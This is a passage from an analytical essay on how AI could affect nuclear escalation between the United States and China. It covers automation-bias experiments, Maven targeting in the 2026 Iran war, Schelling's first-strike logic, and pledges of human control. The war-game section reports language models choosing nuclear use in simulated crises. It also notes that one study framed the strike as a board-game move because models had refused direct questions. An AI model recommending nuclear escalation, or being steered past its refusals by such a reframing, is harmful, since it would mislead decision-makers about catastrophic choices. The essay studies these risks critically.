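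Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that even a system that only describes a situation can push its user towards escalation through its layout or wording. They expect prediction to work well when physical laws govern the outcome, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile, and badly when software has to infer intentions from actions. When a system recommends an option, the user often can't find out why. Systems that answer in ordinary language add to the danger, because people easily overestimate software that converses well.

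### From a satellite image to a president's briefing

Suppose the United States and China are close to war over Taiwan. A satellite photographs a base for DF-26 missiles, and recognition software finds nine vehicles on the road outside that are probably launchers. Cloud hides a second base. A language model condenses this report and forty others into a paragraph that begins "DF-26 launchers have left their bases". The paragraph leaves out both the word "probably" and the cloud over the second base. Its reader can't tell that nobody has seen the second base, or that the missiles may carry conventional warheads.

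A predictive program then estimates whether China is about to attack. Before the launchers moved, analysts put the chance at 10 per cent. They believe China would move its launchers in 90 per cent of cases if it were preparing to attack, and in 60 per cent if it only feared an attack. The movement should raise their estimate to just 14 per cent. But the program was trained on peacetime images, in which launchers left this base on only 5 per cent of days. If it uses 5 per cent in place of 60, it will put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and mistake a defensive movement for preparation to attack, even though it has identified every vehicle correctly.

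A third program ranks the possible responses. Sightings of mobile launchers go out of date within minutes, so a program that scores each option by the number of launchers destroyed will score an immediate strike higher than a delayed one. The list will include waiting for a second image or asking Beijing what is happening only if the designers add those options.

Speed can remove the last chance to catch the mistake. An analyst who needed an hour to write the report might have shown it to a colleague who knew that this brigade practises dispersal whenever tension rises. If the software finishes in two minutes, the briefing can reach the president before that colleague has seen it. Commanders could use the saved time for that check, but the launchers get harder to find in the meantime.

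Better design would prevent some of this. The summary could state which bases nobody has seen, and the prediction could include the assumption behind it. Human staffs also leave doubts out of their reports. General He Weidong's complaint about false reports to China's Central Military Commission was about officers.

However, software can be harder to question if leaders don't know that it contributed to the advice they receive. Shanahan warns that text a language model wrote for some non-nuclear purpose could pass into nuclear planning with nothing to show where it came from. Petrov distrusted his alarm in 1983 partly because he knew which system had raised it and how new that system was. A president who reads "67 per cent" in a staff officer's memo can't tell whether software produced the figure.

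### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of US Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when the advice deserves trust. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes made this error in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

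In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants saw pictures of military aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

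People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. These differences are modest. Changing an answer was also often sensible, because participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin.

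In a later experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, who are training to be US Army officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In rounds where the picture was clear enough to check and the AI was wrong, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

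Military training may explain the gap, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and none had commanded in war. Neither experiment tested Chinese officers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, and keeping that answer is not a rejection of the advice. Each of the 702 people had five of the easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so about 1,560 of these rounds would have included advice, whether or not it agreed with the first answer. The study analysed 1,592 rounds, which is close to that total.

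Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is reasonable in aircraft recognition, where testing is easy. But nobody can test software on real nuclear attacks, so the same habit would be risky for an officer if a contractor called a warning program "extensively tested" based on simulations. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. A decision aid that performed well through years of peace could leave its users less prepared for its first serious mistake.

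The aircraft experiments could not measure how people behave when the system gives no alert. People may fail to act because no alert has sounded, which is how automation bias would contribute to a missed attack. A study of that error would be more relevant to the fears Saalman describes than either aircraft experiment.

### What Maven sped up in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, combines sensor data and uses image recognition to help officers find and select targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, a 20-person team in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

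The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 tested the system on a much larger scale. US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it had once taken. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes. Spending an hour checking each target would have required about 45 officers working eight-hour shifts every day, so a team of 20 could not have done it.

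One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

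The deaths are therefore much better established than AI's role in them. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or whether an officer accepted its output unchecked. If old intelligence was the main cause, the same mistake could have happened without AI. But software that speeds up targeting also delivers outdated targets sooner, leaving officers less time to notice that a building's use has changed.

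Individual vigilance would not solve this, because an army's own procedures can instruct people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, as Kahn and colleagues point out. A commander who demands a target every four minutes and assigns too few people to check them also limits how much scrutiny each target can get.

### Language models in war games

In 2024, two studies raised concerns that language models would give aggressive advice. Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most of the models took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United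 States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Much more capable models have since replaced all the models in both studies.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer language models in February. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, described in words and ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced its intentions, and could lie.

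Payne gave every option a score that the models did not see, and used the scores to define four nuclear thresholds. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each threshold.

| Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
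| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of games, at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical use. The guest essay in AI Frontiers restates this as the models having reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time, which would be a much higher rate. Games lasted about 16 turns on average. If every turn carried the same independent chance of crossing the threshold, a chance of 6 to 12 per cent per turn would produce the figures in the table's second row.

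The definition of nuclear use may also inflate the count. Threatening a strategic strike scores 850, above the 450 that marks tactical use, yet Claude described that threat in one game as "staying below actual nuclear use". A model that went straight from conventional fighting to the threat would still count as having used nuclear weapons. The game also included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. These accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. It had chosen a final warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game.

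The rules also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Even so, no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, however badly it was losing.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A staff officer who wrote "we must decide by midnight" into a request for options might get much more aggressive advice without realising why. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the difference, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates.

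### The same model in three experiments

Two studies from August 2026 examined related questions in different ways. Neither repeated Payne's game, but both included GPT-5.2, so a rough comparison is possible.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision. Each model advised a country that could destroy its only opponent with no risk of retaliation, and was told that the country's leaders expected to win. Several models had refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game.

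*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions about 76 crises involving real countries. The models had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the answers.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
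|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country against a nuclear rival over many turns | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make one move against an opponent that can't retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses for a real nuclear power | Under 2% of answers |

The percentages measure different things, but that can't explain a range this wide. GPT-5.2's answers depend heavily on whether the question resembles a game to win or a policy to recommend, so a defence ministry considering buying the model could not look up a single rate at which it recommends nuclear war.

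Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model launches. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 per cent of runs. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to reason in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while adding one to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent. GPT-5.2 and several other models launched almost every time in any language.

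In the study by Jensen and colleagues, every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The models sometimes took national policy into account; in a small set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its no-first-use pledge. Among the Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and ERNIE least.

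The most practical finding is that the models often answered the same question differently. All five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once will not see this inconsistency. Asking several times would reveal it, but an officer who already wanted a nuclear option could also keep asking until the model recommended one. If a model recommends a nuclear option in 10 per cent of its answers to a question, an officer who asks five times has a 41 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

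### What the games can show about real staffs

In all these experiments the model made the choice, but in a real headquarters people would read its advice, argue about it and probably discard much of it. A more useful experiment would give the same crisis to experienced staffs with and without a language model and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for research of this kind. They also want experts to answer the questions they gave the models, because without those answers nobody can say whether a nuclear threat in 10 per cent of answers is a high rate.

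They also gave models a "none of the above" option in a sample of questions. The models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation. Staff who ask a model to choose from a fixed list may therefore miss a more cautious answer that it would have given to an open question.

The guest essay in AI Frontiers dismisses the scenario of machines starting a nuclear war. It argues that political leaders are too sure of their own judgement to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or to follow its advice against their own view, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, which found none for nuclear decisions, although a secret nuclear project might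 not appear in published requests. The author worries more about arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave people less time to think.

This argument is persuasive about delegation, and nothing in the war games contradicts it, but it is less persuasive about advice. In the invented case above, the president uses his own judgement, but he bases it on an estimate of 67 per cent that should have been 14 per cent. The author accepts that AI can mislead overconfident people, so the disagreement with Chernavskikh and Palayer is smaller than the essay's title suggests.

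The essay also argues that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear war, because nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. That is true of cities and silos, but an attacker would have to find and follow China's road-mobile missiles, much as American drones hunted Iranian launchers in 2026. Tools built to hunt launchers with conventional weapons could also supply information for a decision about using nuclear weapons, even if their designers did not intend that.

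The harm a bad briefing could do depends partly on how many people can challenge it. The US president can order a nuclear strike alone. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that China may require a collective decision, but according to the AI Frontiers essay, the authority rests solely with Xi Jinping as chairman of the Central Military Commission. A group is more likely than one leader to question where a number came from, unless all its members have read the same summary and are afraid to contradict the chairman.

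According to the essay, leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came in the first days, before Kennedy's advisers had talked them through and dropped them. A language model can produce a list of options within a minute of the first report, so leaders may fix on its ideas. Advisers could guard against this by writing their own list before they look at the model's.

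## How each side's fears could feed the other's in a crisis

A misleading briefing in Washington does more harm if Chinese leaders see how the Americans react to it and misread that reaction. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such spirals in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

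### When striking first seems safer than waiting

A simple rule can express the same choice for two nuclear-armed governments. Let F be the loss a country expects if it strikes first, including any retaliation, and S the loss it expects if its opponent strikes first. Leaders who wait, and who put the chance of an enemy strike at p, expect to lose p × S. Leaders who strike expect to lose F. Striking first is the smaller expected loss only if

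p > F/S.

Suppose an enemy first strike would do 100 units of damage to a country. If the country struck first, it would suffer 80, because the enemy could still retaliate with most of its weapons. The country's leaders should wait unless they think an attack is more than 80 per cent likely. If tracking software and missile defences reduced the expected damage from retaliation to 50, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. Leaders who thought an attack 60 per cent likely would now have a reason to strike, although their opponent's intentions had not changed.

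Secure retaliation keeps the threshold near 1. If the opponent could do almost as much damage after being struck as before, F might be 98, and leaders would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that it was about to attack before striking first made sense. Secure retaliation also keeps p low, because each side knows that the other has little to gain by striking.

This is another form of the earlier rule for acting on an alarm. A needless first strike brings a loss of F, and failing to strike first when an attack is coming brings a loss of S − F. Schelling compares the same two losses but states the result as odds. When F is 80, the odds of an attack must exceed 80 to 20, or four to one, which is the same 80 per cent probability as before.

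The rule assumes that waiting does no harm if no attack comes, but a government losing a war over Taiwan could expect harm from waiting. If holding back meant a defeat worth 30 units, the threshold in the first example would fall from 80 to about 71 per cent. The rule also leaves out every option between a nuclear strike and doing nothing, such as dispersing missiles or telephoning the other capital. It counts only damage to the deciding country, so it gives no weight to killing millions of people abroad or breaking a promise of no first use. And no leader could estimate the numbers with any confidence.

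China and the United States would also assign them very different values. A Chinese first strike could not destroy American submarines at sea, so for China F would be almost as large as S. For the United States, F depends on how many Chinese warheads would survive and get through, and tracking software and interceptors might change that number. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) likewise judged that US leaders were unlikely, for the time being, to fear a disarming strike, whereas China had long feared one.

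A deliberate Chinese strike on the whole American arsenal would therefore make little sense. It is easier to imagine China launching on a false warning, or using a few weapons to frighten the United States into stopping a conventional attack. Acton and colleagues describe the second possibility in Russia's case, though Russia has made no promise like China's.

### How fears compound

Schelling asked whether fear of the other side's fear multiplies the danger, and found that among calculating players it need not. In one example, mutual suspicion either changes nothing or makes an attack certain. Each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking for no good reason. If that chance is 20 per cent on each side, both choose to hold back. If it exceeds 50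 per cent on either side, both attack at once.

The spiral returns when the two sides depend on imperfect warning. An operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence of a bomber, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent then has good reason to accept weaker evidence too.

The strength of these reactions matters more than the initial risk. Suppose that in a crisis each side has a 1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, plus half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both chances settle at 2 per cent. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10 per cent. If each adds the other's full chance, both keep rising. These figures are hypothetical, but Schelling's equations have the same structure.

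More accurate software would lower the initial 1 per cent, while software that became more sensitive as tension rose would strengthen each side's reaction to the other. Schelling warned that even a technical improvement in warning could leave both sides with more false alarms, depending on how they then adjusted their systems. In the symmetrical version of the model, both sides would be safest with no warning systems, as long as a successful surprise attack was worth less to them than peace. China was fairly close to having none until it built its satellites, but its silos now give it a reason to want warning.

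Schelling also thought the richer side might gain by paying to improve the other's warning system. By the same reasoning, the United States has some interest in Chinese satellites that don't raise false alarms.

### A crisis over Taiwan, seen from both capitals

Suppose China and the United States are already fighting over Taiwan with conventional weapons. In the table, "documented" means a government has done or practised something similar, "plausible" means specialists consider it a real possibility, and "speculative" means it rests on reasoning alone.

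| Event | Seen from Beijing | Seen from Washington | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China sends missile trucks out of their garrisons | Protecting them from attack | Possible preparation to fire them | Movement documented in exercises |
| US analysts conclude that China may be about to use nuclear weapons | Not visible | A reasonable precaution | Plausible; speculative if software causes the error |
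| US satellites and drones search harder for launchers | The Americans are choosing targets | Ordinary wartime reconnaissance | Documented in other wars |
| US conventional weapons hit launchers, radars or command links | The start of a disarming strike | Part of winning the conventional war | Plausible |
| China fits warheads and prepares to launch on warning | Making sure it can retaliate | The last step before a nuclear attack | Plausible |
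| One side uses a nuclear weapon | Retaliation or a last resort | Retaliation or a last resort | Speculative |

Acton and colleagues describe most of this sequence, though for a war between the two countries in general rather than one over Taiwan. They warn that even if China kept its no-first-use promise, the United States could mistake the dispersal of Chinese missiles for preparation to break it. Chinese crews would also try to hide where they were going, which could make the movement look more suspicious.

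The United States has made a similar mistake before, without machine learning. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was moving nuclear warheads to Egypt. Acton (2020) reports in *Is It a Nuke?* that this belief helped cause an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one. Software trained on peacetime images could make such mistakes more likely, but there is no public evidence that US commanders use such software to predict a Chinese nuclear attack.

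The conventional strikes are the most dangerous step, because China could misread them even if the American plan worked perfectly. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten command and warning systems that serve both kinds of mission, including systems in space or far from the fighting. With Li and Zhao, he describes three ways in which American attacks could alarm China:

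- The United States might deliberately attack a radar or communications link to win the conventional war, without intending to blind China's nuclear forces.
- It might hunt Chinese attack submarines in a way that looks the same as hunting missile submarines. Underwater drones could make this worse, because commanders can use them more aggressively when there is no crew to lose.
- It might destroy a nuclear missile after mistaking it for a conventional one.

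Cyber operations could have the same effect. If Chinese engineers found American code in a command network, they might not be able to tell whether it was there to collect information or to disable the network.

A similar misunderstanding could start with a Chinese attack. China might destroy American early warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past regional missile defences. US leaders might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Even if they didn't, they might fear losing the sensors they would need to find Chinese launchers later, and feel pressure to act while they still could, a period Acton and colleagues call the "damage-limitation window". The United States might respond by striking anti-satellite weapons deeper inside China than it had struck before. It has also threatened nuclear retaliation for attacks on command and warning systems in its 2018 Nuclear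 Posture Review, whose declaratory policy the Pentagon still endorses.

Acton and colleagues reported in 2018 that Chinese specialists did not generally see unintended escalation as a serious risk, and argued that this confidence makes such escalation more likely. Leaders who don't expect misunderstandings take fewer precautions against them in peacetime, and in war they are more likely to assume the worst about the intent behind an ambiguous attack.

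Recent experience gives some reason to doubt that attacks on nuclear-capable forces lead to nuclear war. In June 2025, Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian airfields and disabled an estimated 10 to 13 bombers able to carry nuclear weapons, according to Wan's *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026). Some Russian experts suggested a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but Russian officials did neither. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* notes that several countries have struck dual-capable systems without causing a nuclear war. It adds that such systems can strengthen deterrence, because an attacker who can't be sure how many nuclear targets there are may decide that attacking any of them is too risky.

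The Ukrainian case is reassuring about a single raid on a very large arsenal. Russia kept its missiles and submarines, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. A US campaign against Chinese launchers could last for weeks, and each loss would matter more to China because it has fewer weapons than Russia and its attacker would be nuclear-armed.

### Mistaking a nuclear missile for a conventional one

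Acton argues in the 2020 report that ambiguous missiles are probably more dangerous before launch than after it. Most discussion concerns the period after launch, when the target country has minutes to decide whether the incoming warhead is nuclear. The period before launch can last for weeks, which gives governments time to consider many responses less extreme than a nuclear strike, and they are more likely to choose one of those.

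Acton uses "false positive" for mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, and "false negative" for mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one. Both errors concern what a missile carries, not whether an attack is happening. A false positive before launch could convince US leaders that China was preparing for nuclear war. After launch, it could make them think a nuclear attack had begun.

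A false negative is dangerous mainly before launch. A government might miss a nuclear threat that its opponent meant it to notice, and the opponent might do something more drastic to get its attention. It might also attack the opponent's missiles because it underestimated the risk. After launch, the same error adds little danger, because the warhead is already on its way and its explosion will reveal the mistake.

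In 1962, the Soviet Union sent about 80 coastal defence cruise missiles to Cuba, along with nuclear warheads for them. US intelligence saw the missiles but judged them to be conventional. American officers then planned an invasion without knowing the island's defenders had nuclear weapons. In the same crisis, US leaders assumed that two types of Soviet aircraft carried nuclear weapons, though they had little direct evidence. Acton suggests that leaders often make this assumption when analysts can't give them a firm answer.

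China seems to keep its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, which should help American analysts tell them apart. But the areas where the brigades operate may overlap, and Acton saw signs of growing pressure within China to end the separation. The DF-26 is even harder to classify because its crews can exchange a conventional warhead for a nuclear one, which Leveringhaus (2025) calls "hot swappable". Software that tracked a truck from its garrison might identify its brigade but not the warhead it was carrying.

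Even a small error rate could lead the United States to destroy Chinese nuclear weapons by accident. Suppose a program labels 20 launchers as conventional and is 95 per cent likely to be right about each. If the errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 is nuclear. Acton thinks China may want the United States to face this risk, so that American commanders hesitate to attack its conventional missiles. In that case, better identification would make an accident less likely but would also weaken one form of Chinese deterrence.

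### Beliefs that the other side can't check

Each leader compares p with F/S using his own estimates, so a capability that doesn't exist can still affect a crisis if one leader believes the other side has it. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton says that fear of an American disarming strike could give China or Russia an incentive to use nuclear weapons first "even if that concern is wrong".

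One side could also be wrong about what the other believes. If American software cannot reliably track missile trucks, as the limits of satellites and radar suggest, and the president knows it, the American threshold for a strike stays high. But if Chinese leaders think the president trusts the software, they will expect a strike at a lower level of tension and prepare for it. They might think this because a contractor publicly exaggerated what the software can do, or because American officials wanted to intimidate them.

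The US president could tell Chinese leaders that the software doesn't work, but they would have little reason to believe it. Satellites can photograph silos and launchers, but not the rules officers will use to judge a warning. Schelling identified this problem long before anyone used machine learning to judge warnings. The sensitivity of a warning system depends on future decisions, such as how long officers will wait to be sure. If a government secretly broke an agreement to wait longer, its opponent might not find out until war began.

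Software makes verification harder because its owner can change it quickly. American officials could let Chinese inspectors examine a program for recognising launchers, but the Pentagon could install a different version the next day. Inspection would also show Chinese engineers how to fool the program, so the Pentagon would have good reason to refuse. The Pentagon might also switch the same model from targeting conventional launchers to targeting nuclear ones without changing its code.

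Schelling proposed relying on limits the other side could see, such as forces plainly unsuited to a surprise attack. China's practice of storing warheads away from missiles is partly such a limit, because moving the warheads takes time and an opponent might notice the convoys. China would give up that limit if it raised its forces' alert level to protect itself.

### Alerts, delegated authority and automatic retaliation

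Fitting warheads to missiles and dispersing them would make China's force harder to destroy, but it would also make a mistaken launch physically possible just when Chinese leaders most expected an attack. If China then adopted an early warning counterstrike posture, its leaders would have less time to discover an error.

A government that fears losing its leaders or communications can authorise lower-ranking officers to launch. This makes retaliation more certain but increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war. China's long emphasis on strict central control makes such delegation unlikely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) suggests that authoritarian leaders who distrust their officers may prefer to give more control to algorithms. China's recent purge of missile commanders may give its leaders a reason to do this, but there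 is no evidence that they have.

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch. Horowitz notes that accounts of how it worked differ and that experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

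Automatic retaliation affects both sides of the first-strike rule. Killing the leadership would no longer prevent retaliation, so the opponent faces a larger F and has less reason to strike. But the opponent must also fear that the machine will launch by mistake, which raises p. The net effect depends on how much the opponent trusts the machine not to fail, and its reliability is hard to demonstrate.

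A government might also use automation to make a threat more believable. An opponent may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war over a limited aim, but an automated launch would not depend on the leader's willingness to act. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this works. An earlier version circulated as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025).

The researchers ran two experiments with members of the British public and one with members of Parliament. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft.

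| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No clear difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39 per cent in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

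In the first experiment, the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent supported defying the threat in each version. Participants also put the chance of an accidental Russian launch about 13 points higher when the system was automatic. The second experiment used milder wording and dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

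The politicians' answers don't fit the theory well. The politicians became less willing to defy Russia, but they did not think Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an automatic threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Each politician also saw both versions, which might have encouraged some to answer them differently.

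Participants in every version read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and those in the automated version also read that the system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to establish. The results also concern British reactions to Russia, so they provide little direct evidence of how American or Chinese leaders would behave. The finding is still worrying because it suggests a leader could gain something by giving up control. If both sides did so in the same crisis, neither could easily back down, and one sensor error could start a war.

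### Why uncertainty about AI could make leaders more careful

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, gives reasons in the 2026 article to expect more restraint. Leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want equipment that works. Horowitz doubts that armed forces would fully automate nuclear warning, because they are increasingly aware of AI's weaknesses. They also test important systems strictly, and the difficulty of testing AI has already slowed the US military's adoption of it.

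Horowitz expects attitudes to a new technology to pass through three stages. At first people trust it too much, which encourages automation bias. After accidents and disappointments, they may trust it less than it deserves. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, but too little trust can also cause harm if officers ignore a program that has correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz thinks slightly too much distrust could be useful in missile warning, to guard against overreliance on the software.

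Horowitz expects countries that are confident they could retaliate to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, and countries that feel vulnerable to be more tempted by automation. On this reasoning, the United States would probably be cautious. China's behaviour is harder to predict, because American tracking and missile defence might weaken its leaders' confidence that they could retaliate.

China's build-up could make its leaders more willing to wait before acting on an alert from warning software, even as it alarms the United States. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) describes China's forces as increasingly diverse and survivable. In September 2025, China paraded nuclear weapons for land, sea and air together for the first time.

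Zatsepina (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that the hopeful cases for AI assume transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which rival nuclear powers rarely have. Even AI that worked as designed could cause escalation if it interpreted a signal through its owner's ideas about deterrence. The article's main case is Russia, and its argument is conceptual. Horowitz also acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

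An American president who doubted the tracking software would be less likely to order a disarming strike. But Chinese leaders could not observe that doubt, and if they planned for the worst, they would assume that the president trusted the software.

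## What pledges of human control cover and leave out

China and the United States have both promised that people, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their promises differ in how much of the work leading up to that decision they cover, and none limits the software that could find hidden missiles.

### The promises of 2022 to 2025

The United States made the first and broadest promise. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" should cover at least some of the work of warning centres and briefing staffs. But Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), finds it unclear whether "the loop" in such promises includes assessing early warning data or recommending targets. Britain and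 France joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022.

The current administration's position is less certain. General Cotton repeated the 2022 wording to senators in March 2025. Congress has also made it policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, though it did not prohibit any particular system. But in 2026 Colby endorsed the declaratory policy of the 2018 review, which predates the human-in-the-loop promise. The Pentagon is also keeping its new guidance on nuclear planning secret.

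Presidents Biden and Xi made the only joint promise about nuclear weapons on 16 November 2024, when they met beside a summit in Lima, Peru (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). According to the American account, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". The Chinese state news agency's version adds "instead of AI". Neither version mentions warning, advice or targeting. The promise is also informal, and Perry World House pointed out in November 2026 that governments had still not formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions.

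Four months before the Lima meeting, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) explained that such a promise had little appeal for China because the United States had already made it unilaterally. China would seem to be giving way while the Americans gave up nothing new. Xi may have agreed because China gave up little too. Chinese leaders have long insisted on strict personal control of nuclear weapons, and the promise covered only the final decision, so they could still use AI everywhere else.

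China's own statements are vaguer. Its November 2025 arms control white paper applies the principle of human control to "relevant weapon systems" without specifying nuclear ones. AsiaOne reported that China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026, in similarly general terms, that weapons should remain under human control.

### What Trump and Xi added in 2026

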